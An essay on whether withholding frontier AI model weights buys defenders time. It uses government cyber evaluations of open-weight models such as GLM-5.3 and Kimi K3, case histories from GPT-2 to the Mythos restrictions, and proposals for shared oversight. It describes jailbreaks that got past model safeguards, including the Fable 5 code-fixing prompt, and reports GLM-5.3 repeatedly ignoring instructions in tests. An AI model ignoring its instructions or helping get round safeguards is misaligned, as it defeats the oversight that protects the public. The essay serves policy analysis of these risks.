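UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied mainly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

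The difference was greatest for the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The US models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

Kimi K3 was less far behind on The Last Ones. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. No model had done so before April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Kimi K3 was thus three or four months behind in completing the attack at all, but further behind in reliability, since by July the best closed-weight models were succeeding six or seven times in ten.

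UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. They switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so those models would have given an ordinary customer less hacking help than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### The December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

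Chinese developers narrowed the gap within weeks. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading US models on a test of finding known flaws and scored just below them on ExploitBench. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners. The weights were public by mid-September.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's next model with one that Anthropic had released in June under restricted access. AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) explains that both models had the same hacking tools and that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. The smallest network had antivirus software on every machine and no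 weak login methods.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Completed one attempt | Came close but completed none |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network | Completed none | Completed none |

These figures come from Martin (2026), *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. The difference between the models could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better hacker. A model that succeeds one time in five on average will complete three or more of ten attempts about a third of the time.

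Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on the smallest network, which is still very little. The model refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to alter or trick it. Moonshot had removed hacking data from the model's training, but this evidently did not make it harmless.

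The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and Martin quotes AISI's warning that the results may not apply to a well-defended network. Closed-weight models also remain ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both broken into Zero Energy.

### How much time withholding bought

Mythos 5 came out in June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about five months later, in November. If Anthropic had published Mythos 5's weights, everyone would have had its abilities in June. Some people waited less, because Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers from October. Moonshot could still close the account of a customer it caught misusing the model on those servers.

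The interval was similar for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. In the researchers' tests, simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

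Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview's weights can produce a gap of five months only if every other leading developer withholds too. Within a month of the Mythos Preview announcement, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, completing The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. OpenAI kept those weights private too. If it had published them when it released GPT-5.5 in April, Anthropic's decision would have delayed public access to this level of capability by a few weeks at most.

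A single publisher of open-weight models can add even less delay by withholding a model. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, people could still have downloaded GLM-5.3, which came out about two months earlier and is not much less capable.

If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match the best closed-weight models of December 2026 between April and July 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects this in 2027. AISI was more cautious in July, when it wrote that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open-weight models have since repeated those jumps on several tests.

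### What defenders can do in five months

The delay is useful for defence only if defenders can use the closed-weight model while attackers can't. Suppose they start work as soon as it comes out. The time during which attackers have the ability and the defence isn't ready is then:

exposure = time the defence takes − capability gap (or zero, if the gap is longer)

The durations in the following table are invented, and the gap is five months.

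| Defence | Time it takes | Exposure if the developer publishes at once | Exposure if it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a browser that updates itself | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| Replacing old factory control systems | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| Developing and distributing a vaccine | 36 months | 36 months | 31 months |

Software makers can do a lot in this time. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But users are safe from a flaw only once someone has written a fix and they have installed it, and a fix can itself help attackers.

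*AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used Firefox's own security fixes to build attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. This was possible because Firefox's developers publish a fix in the browser's public code before they send the update to users. GLM-5.3 worked out from the fixes what the flaws were, and its attacks needed only a single click from the victim. A software maker that finds hundreds of flaws before open-weight models can find them therefore has to get the updates to users quickly, or its published fixes will give attackers a list of weaknesses.

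The delay also can't protect software that nobody maintains or machines that nobody updates. A later model may easily find a flaw that Mythos Preview missed, so defenders need access to each new generation. But a flaw that everyone has patched stays fixed when the next open-weight model appears.

Biological defence is much slower to develop. Amodei expects it to take years even in the best case. A five-month delay would shorten a three-year exposure by only about a seventh. Governments could make better use of the delay by adopting measures that need no new science, such as requiring companies to screen DNA orders. They could do much of that now, without waiting for a dangerous model.

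Even a delay too short to complete a defence may save lives. Greenblatt's very uncertain estimate is that models that help amateurs make biological weapons would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. At that rate, a five-month delay would prevent about 40,000 deaths, provided that the defence was ready on the same date with or without the delay.

Nobody knows whether the gap in biology is also about five months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed-weight models on hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. But a gap of a few months on written tasks could be larger or smaller in a laboratory, where beginners using AI have often failed for practical reasons.

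### Whether the delay is worth having

If open-weight models catch up so quickly, one developer's decision to withhold may seem pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, Uren (2026) argued that it was no longer possible to confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. He was writing about a warning in which the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told organisations to prepare.

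Uren was right that organisations should prepare, but wrong about the timing. A month later, Kimi K3, which was about to become the strongest open-weight model, failed to use any of the 41 Chrome flaws to take full control of the target. Open-weight models did not match Mythos Preview until about September, and defenders could use the months in between to prepare.

Sceptics also doubt that Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to withhold. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* mentions their argument that GPT-5.5 was about as capable and its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence that wide access to a hosted model is tolerable, but little evidence that releasing the weights would be, because OpenAI could still block requests and ban customers.

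The case for withholding weights is strongest when people treat it as a delay and plan how to use the time. A short delay limits the drawbacks of withholding as well as the benefits. If an equally good open-weight model appears after five months, researchers, startups and others who need the weights wait only five months. Neither side can consistently claim that the gap is too short for withholding to reduce harm but long enough for it to greatly damage competition.

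However, this applies to a single model. If all developers withheld their models, nobody would publish an equally good one, and both the protection and the drawbacks would last much longer. A rule that binds every developer therefore needs a stronger justification than one company's choice to wait, and a way to decide when the waiting should end.

### Distillation and chips

The gap could change if it became harder or easier for open-weight developers to learn from closed-weight models. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies that sell access to a model can't easily prevent distillation, because customers need to see the model's answers.

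The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for hacking help, so a developer training a model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. If so, safeguards on a hosted model also slow the spread of dangerous skills to other models.

Later events suggest that any such benefit is brief. GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview by September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5 by November. The developers of GLM and Kimi may have found ways around the filters, or their models may have acquired the skill through general training in programming. If the skill came from general training, blocking answers about hacking would not be enough to keep such models behind.

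Access to chips also limits how soon open-weight models can catch up. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so tighter limits on selling chips to China might widen the gap between open-weight and withheld models, and looser limits might narrow it.

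The number of chips can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon has far better access to them than Moonshot, but Amazon's open-weight Ergo is about three months further behind. The gap also depends on which models companies choose to release. An American developer with the best chips could close it in a day by publishing its strongest model.

Chips also affect who can use a model after its release. To run the largest open-weight models, most people would have to rent servers from a company that might notice misuse. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Someone who wants to hack in complete privacy may therefore have to wait several months longer for a model with the same capabilities than someone willing to rent a server.

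## Models that were held back or released in stages

Developers and governments have limited access to models they feared could cause harm often enough that the results can be compared. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Meta tried to restrict its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in 2023. In 2026, Anthropic, the US government and Z.ai each restricted access to models that were good at hacking.

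### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any text in a plausible style. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It published a version with 124 million weights immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November.

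OpenAI made these decisions alone, but it gave several outside research groups early access and learned from their work. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Because the largest version's text was hardly more convincing than the August version's, OpenAI had a good reason to release it. Less reassuringly, researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

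By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The feared flood of fake news did not follow the full release either, so the delay does not explain its absence. GPT-2 shows that a developer can overestimate a danger, but it is poor evidence about models that can break into computers, because the worst anyone feared from GPT-2 was persuasive text.

The delay lost some of its value in August 2019, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. But OpenAI had promised only to review its strategy after six months, so it could have stopped at any stage without publishing the full version.

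### The LLaMA leak, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights. Researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. Meta decided each application itself, hoping to prevent misuse, but every successful applicant received a complete copy. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

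Meta asked sites to remove the files but could not retrieve the copies people already had. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had run a LLaMA model on a laptop, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest model to follow instructions.

Screening is bound to fail if enough people receive the weights. Suppose each of n recipients has the same independent chance p of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is then:

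1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent with ten recipients and 99 per cent with a thousand. Better screening lowers each recipient's chance of leaking, but a developer that wants many researchers to benefit has to share the weights with more people.

The leak is strong evidence that Meta's method could not contain a model, but much weaker evidence about whether a leak is dangerous, because LLaMA had little dangerous capability. Meta still published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, this time for most commercial uses as well as research.

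### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic withheld the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and let chosen organisations use the model through a controlled service. These organisations could have misused their accounts, but they could not leak the weights because they never received them. Anthropic feared that attackers with little skill would use the model to find unknown flaws in software and build complete attacks. The model found one flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

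Outside tests partly confirmed the danger. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The simulated networks had no defenders, as in AISI's December tests.

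The speed at which models were improving at hacking was another reason for caution. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. Anthropic therefore had much better evidence for restricting its model than OpenAI had for GPT-2.

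Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost at more than $100 million. Anthropic alone chose the first members (Nolan, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, 2026). All of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were American technology firms whose software supports many of the world's critical systems. Anthropic also briefed the US government and began arranging access for some of its departments.

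The members found 10,000 flaws, but that number doesn't show how many were fixed or how many would have been found without Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs by other means, and that the security company Aisle claimed to have beaten Mythos in several tests. If other tools are nearly as good, the restriction did less harm to organisations without access, but it also did less to hinder attackers.

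Many organisations wanted access but didn't have it. The Bank of England pressed Anthropic to include British banks, and ten days after the announcement it said the banks would begin to get access the following week. At meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, policymakers worried that such models could expose weaknesses throughout the banking system. Regulators and executives, particularly in Europe, said they still had no access or did not fully understand what the model had found.

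When one company chooses who gets access, its choices may not match the public's needs. Starting with the makers of widely used software was sensible, because one fix by Microsoft or Apple protects many people. But banks also run their own software that no outside supplier will check, and a central bank with enough influence to get a meeting can ask for help more easily than a hospital or a small country's water company.

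Outsiders got an unusually full description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public. Outsiders can use a model card to question a developer's reasoning, but they need the model itself to repeat the developer's tests.

### Bengio's objection

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, objected to Anthropic having the authority to make the decision, an objection that would apply even if it had chosen its partners perfectly. In an interview with Nolan in April 2026, he said it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and he asked about the companies and countries that had been left out.

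Bengio wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. He also wants governments, above all the US government, to require developers to ensure their models don't damage critical infrastructure in other countries. Because an attack can cross borders, he thinks any serious response must include an agreement with China. He has separately proposed a network of laboratories under shared oversight.

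Bengio has long supported open-source software and still sees democratic benefits in openness, but he did not propose publication as the answer to private control. He warned that open models could become more dangerous than Mythos, because users can strip out their safeguards and criminals would get the hacking ability directly. He estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones and thought this lag did little to reduce the risk.

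He is also less sure than he was that publishing ordinary software code makes it safer. The traditional argument is that more people can inspect public code and fix its flaws. But AI can now search that code for weaknesses much faster than people can, so an attacker may benefit first.

Bengio's two positions are consistent, but acting on them required a public body that could both widen access and refuse publication, and none existed in April. Anthropic would have kept the choice while one was being created. Two months later a government did take a decision away from the company, though not in the way Bengio had recommended.

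### The US access order of June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking. It offered Mythos 5, a version without those safeguards, only to vetted organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

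The government used its export control powers and did not publish the order. The Record's *Anthropic says US government forced it to disable cybersecurity AI models* describes this as apparently the first use of such powers to restrict AI models themselves rather than chips and other hardware.

Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. By its account, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Testers from the government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a method that worked broadly.

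Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials blamed Anthropic, saying it had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had released Fable 5 knowing that someone might jailbreak it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the Treasury Secretary the day before the order to express concern about jailbreaks. Anthropic answered that the government had explicitly approved the release. Neither the order nor the evidence for it was public, so outsiders had no good way to judge between these accounts.

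The order's narrow scope is easier to criticise. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) points out that the order did not apply to OpenAI, whose models had shown comparable abilities. A criminal who wanted hacking help could try those models instead. A legitimate security team could also switch, but would lose time moving its work and might have to apply again for special access.

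Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5. The loss was more than an inconvenience for security teams, because many have foreign members or protect systems in several countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction can slow repairs, split teams and encourage less transparent workarounds. DHInsights reports a similar concern from Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, who did not want to cut American defenders off from the best secure tools. Bennie Thompson, a Democrat, objected that political appointees were making such decisions instead of experts.

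Defenders outside the United States had even less recourse. The order was based on nationality rather than intent, so it treated an allied country's bank the same as a hostile country's hackers. Customers abroad couldn't vote out the government that made the decision or keep a copy of the model.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the day after the order. The South China Morning Post described the launch as part of a wider effort by Chinese companies to attract people looking for alternatives to Western models. The timing doesn't prove that the order led anyone to adopt Z.ai's model, but a company that had lost its main security tool overnight had an obvious reason to want one that nobody could switch off.

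Anthropic had made Fable 5 available worldwide again by July 4, so the interruption lasted about three weeks at most. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company also published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A shared scale could help with the next dispute, because the two sides had disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a whole model. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

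The episode shows that a government can make a closed-weight model unavailable to everyone within hours. There is no evidence that the withdrawal prevented an attack, and it may have discouraged later cooperation. A legal expert told Bloomberg Government that voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government was at risk. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent procedure based on technical facts.

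### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Z.ai delayed publishing its own model for similar reasons. In *GLM-5.3*, the model's description on Hugging Face, the company reports that the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected. The company kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, but the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.0 per cent.

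On August 14 Z.ai announced that it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after safety tests and work on the safeguards. Selected security partners would use the model first, and access would then widen. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted by Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open-weight release for safety reasons before. He saw the delay as a sign that risk management in China was maturing. Concordia works with Z.ai on safety, so Wagner is well informed but not independent.

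The first two stages overlapped. A day after the announcement, ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model. Any period when only vetted partners had access came before the public announcement. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, so subscribers may not have had every function the partners had.

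ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai and its early partners found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. One flaw was in code written forty years earlier. The partners were Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security companies or laboratories, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Z.ai set up a public site to disclose flaws and offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

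The partners' results did not show what would happen to the safeguards after publication. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training would come with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged, according to Axios, that it could not control how people would change or use the model.

Z.ai published the weights on August 28, two weeks after the announcement. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only for organisations with a yearly turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. That condition concerns large cloud companies and would not hinder a criminal. The model's page has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in a single month, though many may be repeats by the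 same users, and 37 compressed versions.

The description that accompanies the weights lists many benchmark scores but no findings from the two weeks of safety tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests found problems, whether Z.ai fixed them, or how much the safeguards improved.

Most of the independent evidence came later. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights were released, and 12 days after that, Fasano and colleagues reported how easily they had got past the safeguards. In late October the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety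 Institute released its evaluation on October 30. The institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

None of these findings could affect the decision to publish. Evaluators could have run much the same tests on Z.ai's servers beforehand, as AISI and CAISI had done with Kimi K3 in July. But two weeks is a short time for such work, especially for an evaluator that also has to arrange access and study the results.

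Z.ai had probably already decided to publish the model when it announced the delay. It gave the approximate publication date in the announcement, named no result that would make it wait longer, and then kept to the date. It may have been willing to stop without saying so publicly. The framework it later wrote with Concordia AI is more demanding. Tse and colleagues argue that tests should trigger precautions at a lower level of danger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because hosted models have other controls that reduce some of the risk. They acknowledge that nobody has yet set thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

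Competitors reacted with alarm, and on August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near those of the best models would probably make cyber threats grow faster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests, based on early tests of other open-weight models, that the threat may be smaller than they fear. But those tests included the July assessment of Kimi K3, which is much less capable at hacking than GLM-5.3, so they are only limited reassurance. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the company Dream reported that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

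### Who decided, and what could have changed the decision

The five cases differ most in how the restriction ended and whether anyone could have restored it.

| Case | Who decided | How long the restriction lasted | How it ended | Could the decider have restored it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Almost nine months | OpenAI published the largest version | No |
| LLaMA | Meta | About a week | Someone leaked the weights | No |
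| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About five months before open-weight models had similar abilities | Other developers caught up; the weights stayed private | Only for its own model |
| Fable 5 and the June order | The US government | Three weeks at most for Fable 5 | Anthropic made Fable 5 available again | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Two weeks | Z.ai published on schedule | No |

Anthropic knew its model well and acted before attackers had anything similar, which gave defenders an advantage. But it was accountable to nobody for its choice of partners, and organisations it overlooked could only ask to be included. The US government had more authority to decide on the public's behalf, but it used that authority in secret, against one company, and apparently with little thought for defenders. Its decision was therefore no better informed or fairer than Anthropic's.

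Z.ai's approach gave the most people access. Small security teams and foreign companies that Anthropic had left out could download GLM-5.3, keep it and adapt it. Criminals could do the same, and Z.ai could not recall those copies, whatever anyone found later. Z.ai presented the model as protection for defenders who could not get Mythos, but it could have given many more of them access through its own service while it waited for independent results.

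Releasing a model in stages is useful if what is learned in one stage could change the next. OpenAI came closer to this than Z.ai did, because it spaced its releases over months, gave researchers the unreleased model, and published findings about how much each larger version added. But it did not say in advance what result would have made it stop, so nobody can say whether a worse score in the Cornell survey would have kept the largest GPT-2 private.

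A developer can remove that doubt by stating before testing begins which result will decide the release and who will judge it. For a model like GLM-5.3, the limit should be on hacking ability, because users can remove the safeguards. Z.ai could have promised to delay publication if an outside evaluator found that the model could complete a multi-stage attack. Irregular's later test suggests that GLM-5.3 would have exceeded that limit. Z.ai would then have had to keep the model on its servers for longer. Software makers would have had time to repair some of the 2,436 flaws before everyone had the model that found them.

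## How oversight by several institutions could work

Z.ai itself chose the tests for GLM-5.3, judged the results and set the publication date. Under multi-institution oversight, different bodies would do these jobs, and at least one of them could overrule the developer. *AI Governance at the Frontier*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares five American proposals. It examines who should have primary oversight, who could take on which tasks, and whether the proposed tools would achieve their aims, questions whose answers differ from task to task.

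### Dividing the work

The table shows one reasonable division of the work, which combines ideas from several proposals.

| Task | Who could do it | Why the developer shouldn't do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | A government regulator, advised by AI safety institutes and specialists in biology and cybersecurity | It could move a limit that its own model has passed |
| Testing | Independent evaluators, including government institutes | It could choose a lenient tester |
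| Granting access | A board of researchers, public bodies and civil society groups | It could favour its partners and turn away critics |
| Deciding on release | A regulator, or a panel that can overrule the developer | It has a commercial interest in the answer |
| Keeping the weights secure | The developer, with outside inspectors | Other people would suffer most of the harm from a theft |
| Responding to incidents | The developer, the sites that host models, and national security or health agencies | It cannot reach copies on other people's computers |

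Thresholds should be set before testing, because a limit chosen afterward is easy to adjust to fit the results. Özcan and colleagues would ideally leave this to a global standards body such as ISO, but they think ISO works too slowly for AI. In the meantime, they want government safety institutes to set the limits with help from specialists. They base this approach on the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the chemical weapons treaty.

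ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government must have final authority over standards, because developers have gone back on safety commitments and allegedly reinterpreted their own requirements. But governments can misuse that authority, as the secret order against Anthropic suggests. A limit that the regulator publishes before testing constrains both developers and the government.

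The power to refuse publication need not affect many models. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on Dries Buytaert's website, would allow refusal only when product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Under that test, most developers would never come before a release panel.

Handling incidents is the hardest task to assign once a model's weights are public. Tse and colleagues suggest that sites hosting models check users' identities, and that developers, hosts and others share early warnings of misuse. But when people upload altered versions of a model, the original restrictions on its use often disappear.

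### Substitutes for publication

Seger and colleagues looked for other ways to provide three benefits of publication: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI.

A developer can evaluate a model by releasing it in stages through an API and watching what people do with it at each stage. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, that is a strong sign that people would misuse published weights. The developer may lose customers to less careful competitors while it waits, so Seger and colleagues suggest regulation that binds the whole industry.

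Outside auditors can examine a model more deeply, but a developer that picks its own auditor can pick a friendly one. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to consider compulsory audits. Auditors would publish their reports or send them to a government overseer, and developers would have to respond.

A developer can also pay members of the public to report dangerous behaviour. An early OpenAI trial with ChatGPT attracted more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in API credits, but few revealed problems that OpenAI's own testers had missed. Such schemes cost little and let critics take part, but participants cannot study or alter the weights.

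Safety researchers often need to fine-tune a model and examine its workings. Seger and colleagues propose a research API that would let approved teams do both, and see more of the model's workings than ordinary customers can. They expect developers with too many applicants to favour people they know or who serve their market interests, so they suggest that a body representing several groups decide who gets access.

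That body should also decide how deep researchers' access goes. Otherwise they may be free to publish whatever they find but able to study only the questions the developer allows. They may not know what to ask for, because a developer has little reason to reveal its suspicions about its own model.

Seger and colleagues suggested that the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, could take on this role. But if one institute advised on thresholds, tested models and controlled research access, its mistakes would affect half the tasks in the table. A separate access board would take longer to set up, but it would let researchers seek access even if the institute disliked their work.

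Wider control is the hardest benefit to replace. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising" AI: letting more people develop it, use it, profit from it, or make decisions about it. Publishing weights helps most with development and least with decisions. People can also benefit from a model without using it. For example, a few controlled laboratories could run a drug-discovery model that can also design poisons, and the resulting medicines could go to everyone who needs them.

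To share decisions, a company could consult a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to represent the public. It could also give a public trust a "golden share", which outvotes all other shares. The golden share is much stronger, because the company can ignore an assembly's advice.

Any such system could come under the influence of the companies it oversees. Large firms can send lawyers and engineers to every consultation, which a volunteer open-source project can't do. Seger and colleagues would include open-source communities, academics and civil society when governments write the rules. These groups would probably need public money to take part on equal terms.

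### Downloads for verified users

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes releasing models in tiers. Developers would publish most models as they do now. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights.

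Özcan and colleagues base the verified downloads on dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to genetic and health data. Writing in Transformer, they add that some weights might be available only for approved uses.

The comparison with medical data is more useful for checking applicants than for limiting the damage from a leak. As Meta found with LLaMA, one leak can make a model available to everyone. Seger and colleagues suggest marking each copy with a unique fingerprint, which might identify who leaked the model but would not get the weights back. For the most dangerous models, sandboxes are safer than downloads. But someone has to pay to run and monitor them, and they don't suit every experiment.

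A tier is also of little use if each country or company defines it differently. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed-weight Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Soon afterwards DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure that danger, so they don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but there was no common threshold for judging whether it was.

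Government institutes may not agree on a common test soon. Özcan and colleagues note that Britain's institute concentrates on the most advanced models, while Singapore's focuses more on particular applications. They hope that an international network of institutes can align the tests.

They also ask whether some models will become too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They accept that withholding such models may be safest, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree to it. People in poorer countries would have good reason to object if only rich countries agreed. Seats on the access board and cheap hosted access would partly address this objection, but poorer countries would still depend on a service that someone else could switch off.

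### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio (2023) warned in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that if only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the strongest models, whoever controls those models could become dangerously powerful. He proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies, each with a public mission.

The laboratories would be independent non-profit organisations that governments mostly fund but do not run. They would develop safe AI systems to defend people against "rogue" ones, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person intended them to. Their rules would forbid them from seeking military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set common safety standards and might pool computing power and some of the funding. Bengio would link it to a global body such as the United Nations to prevent a few rich countries from holding all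 the power at the expense of poorer ones.

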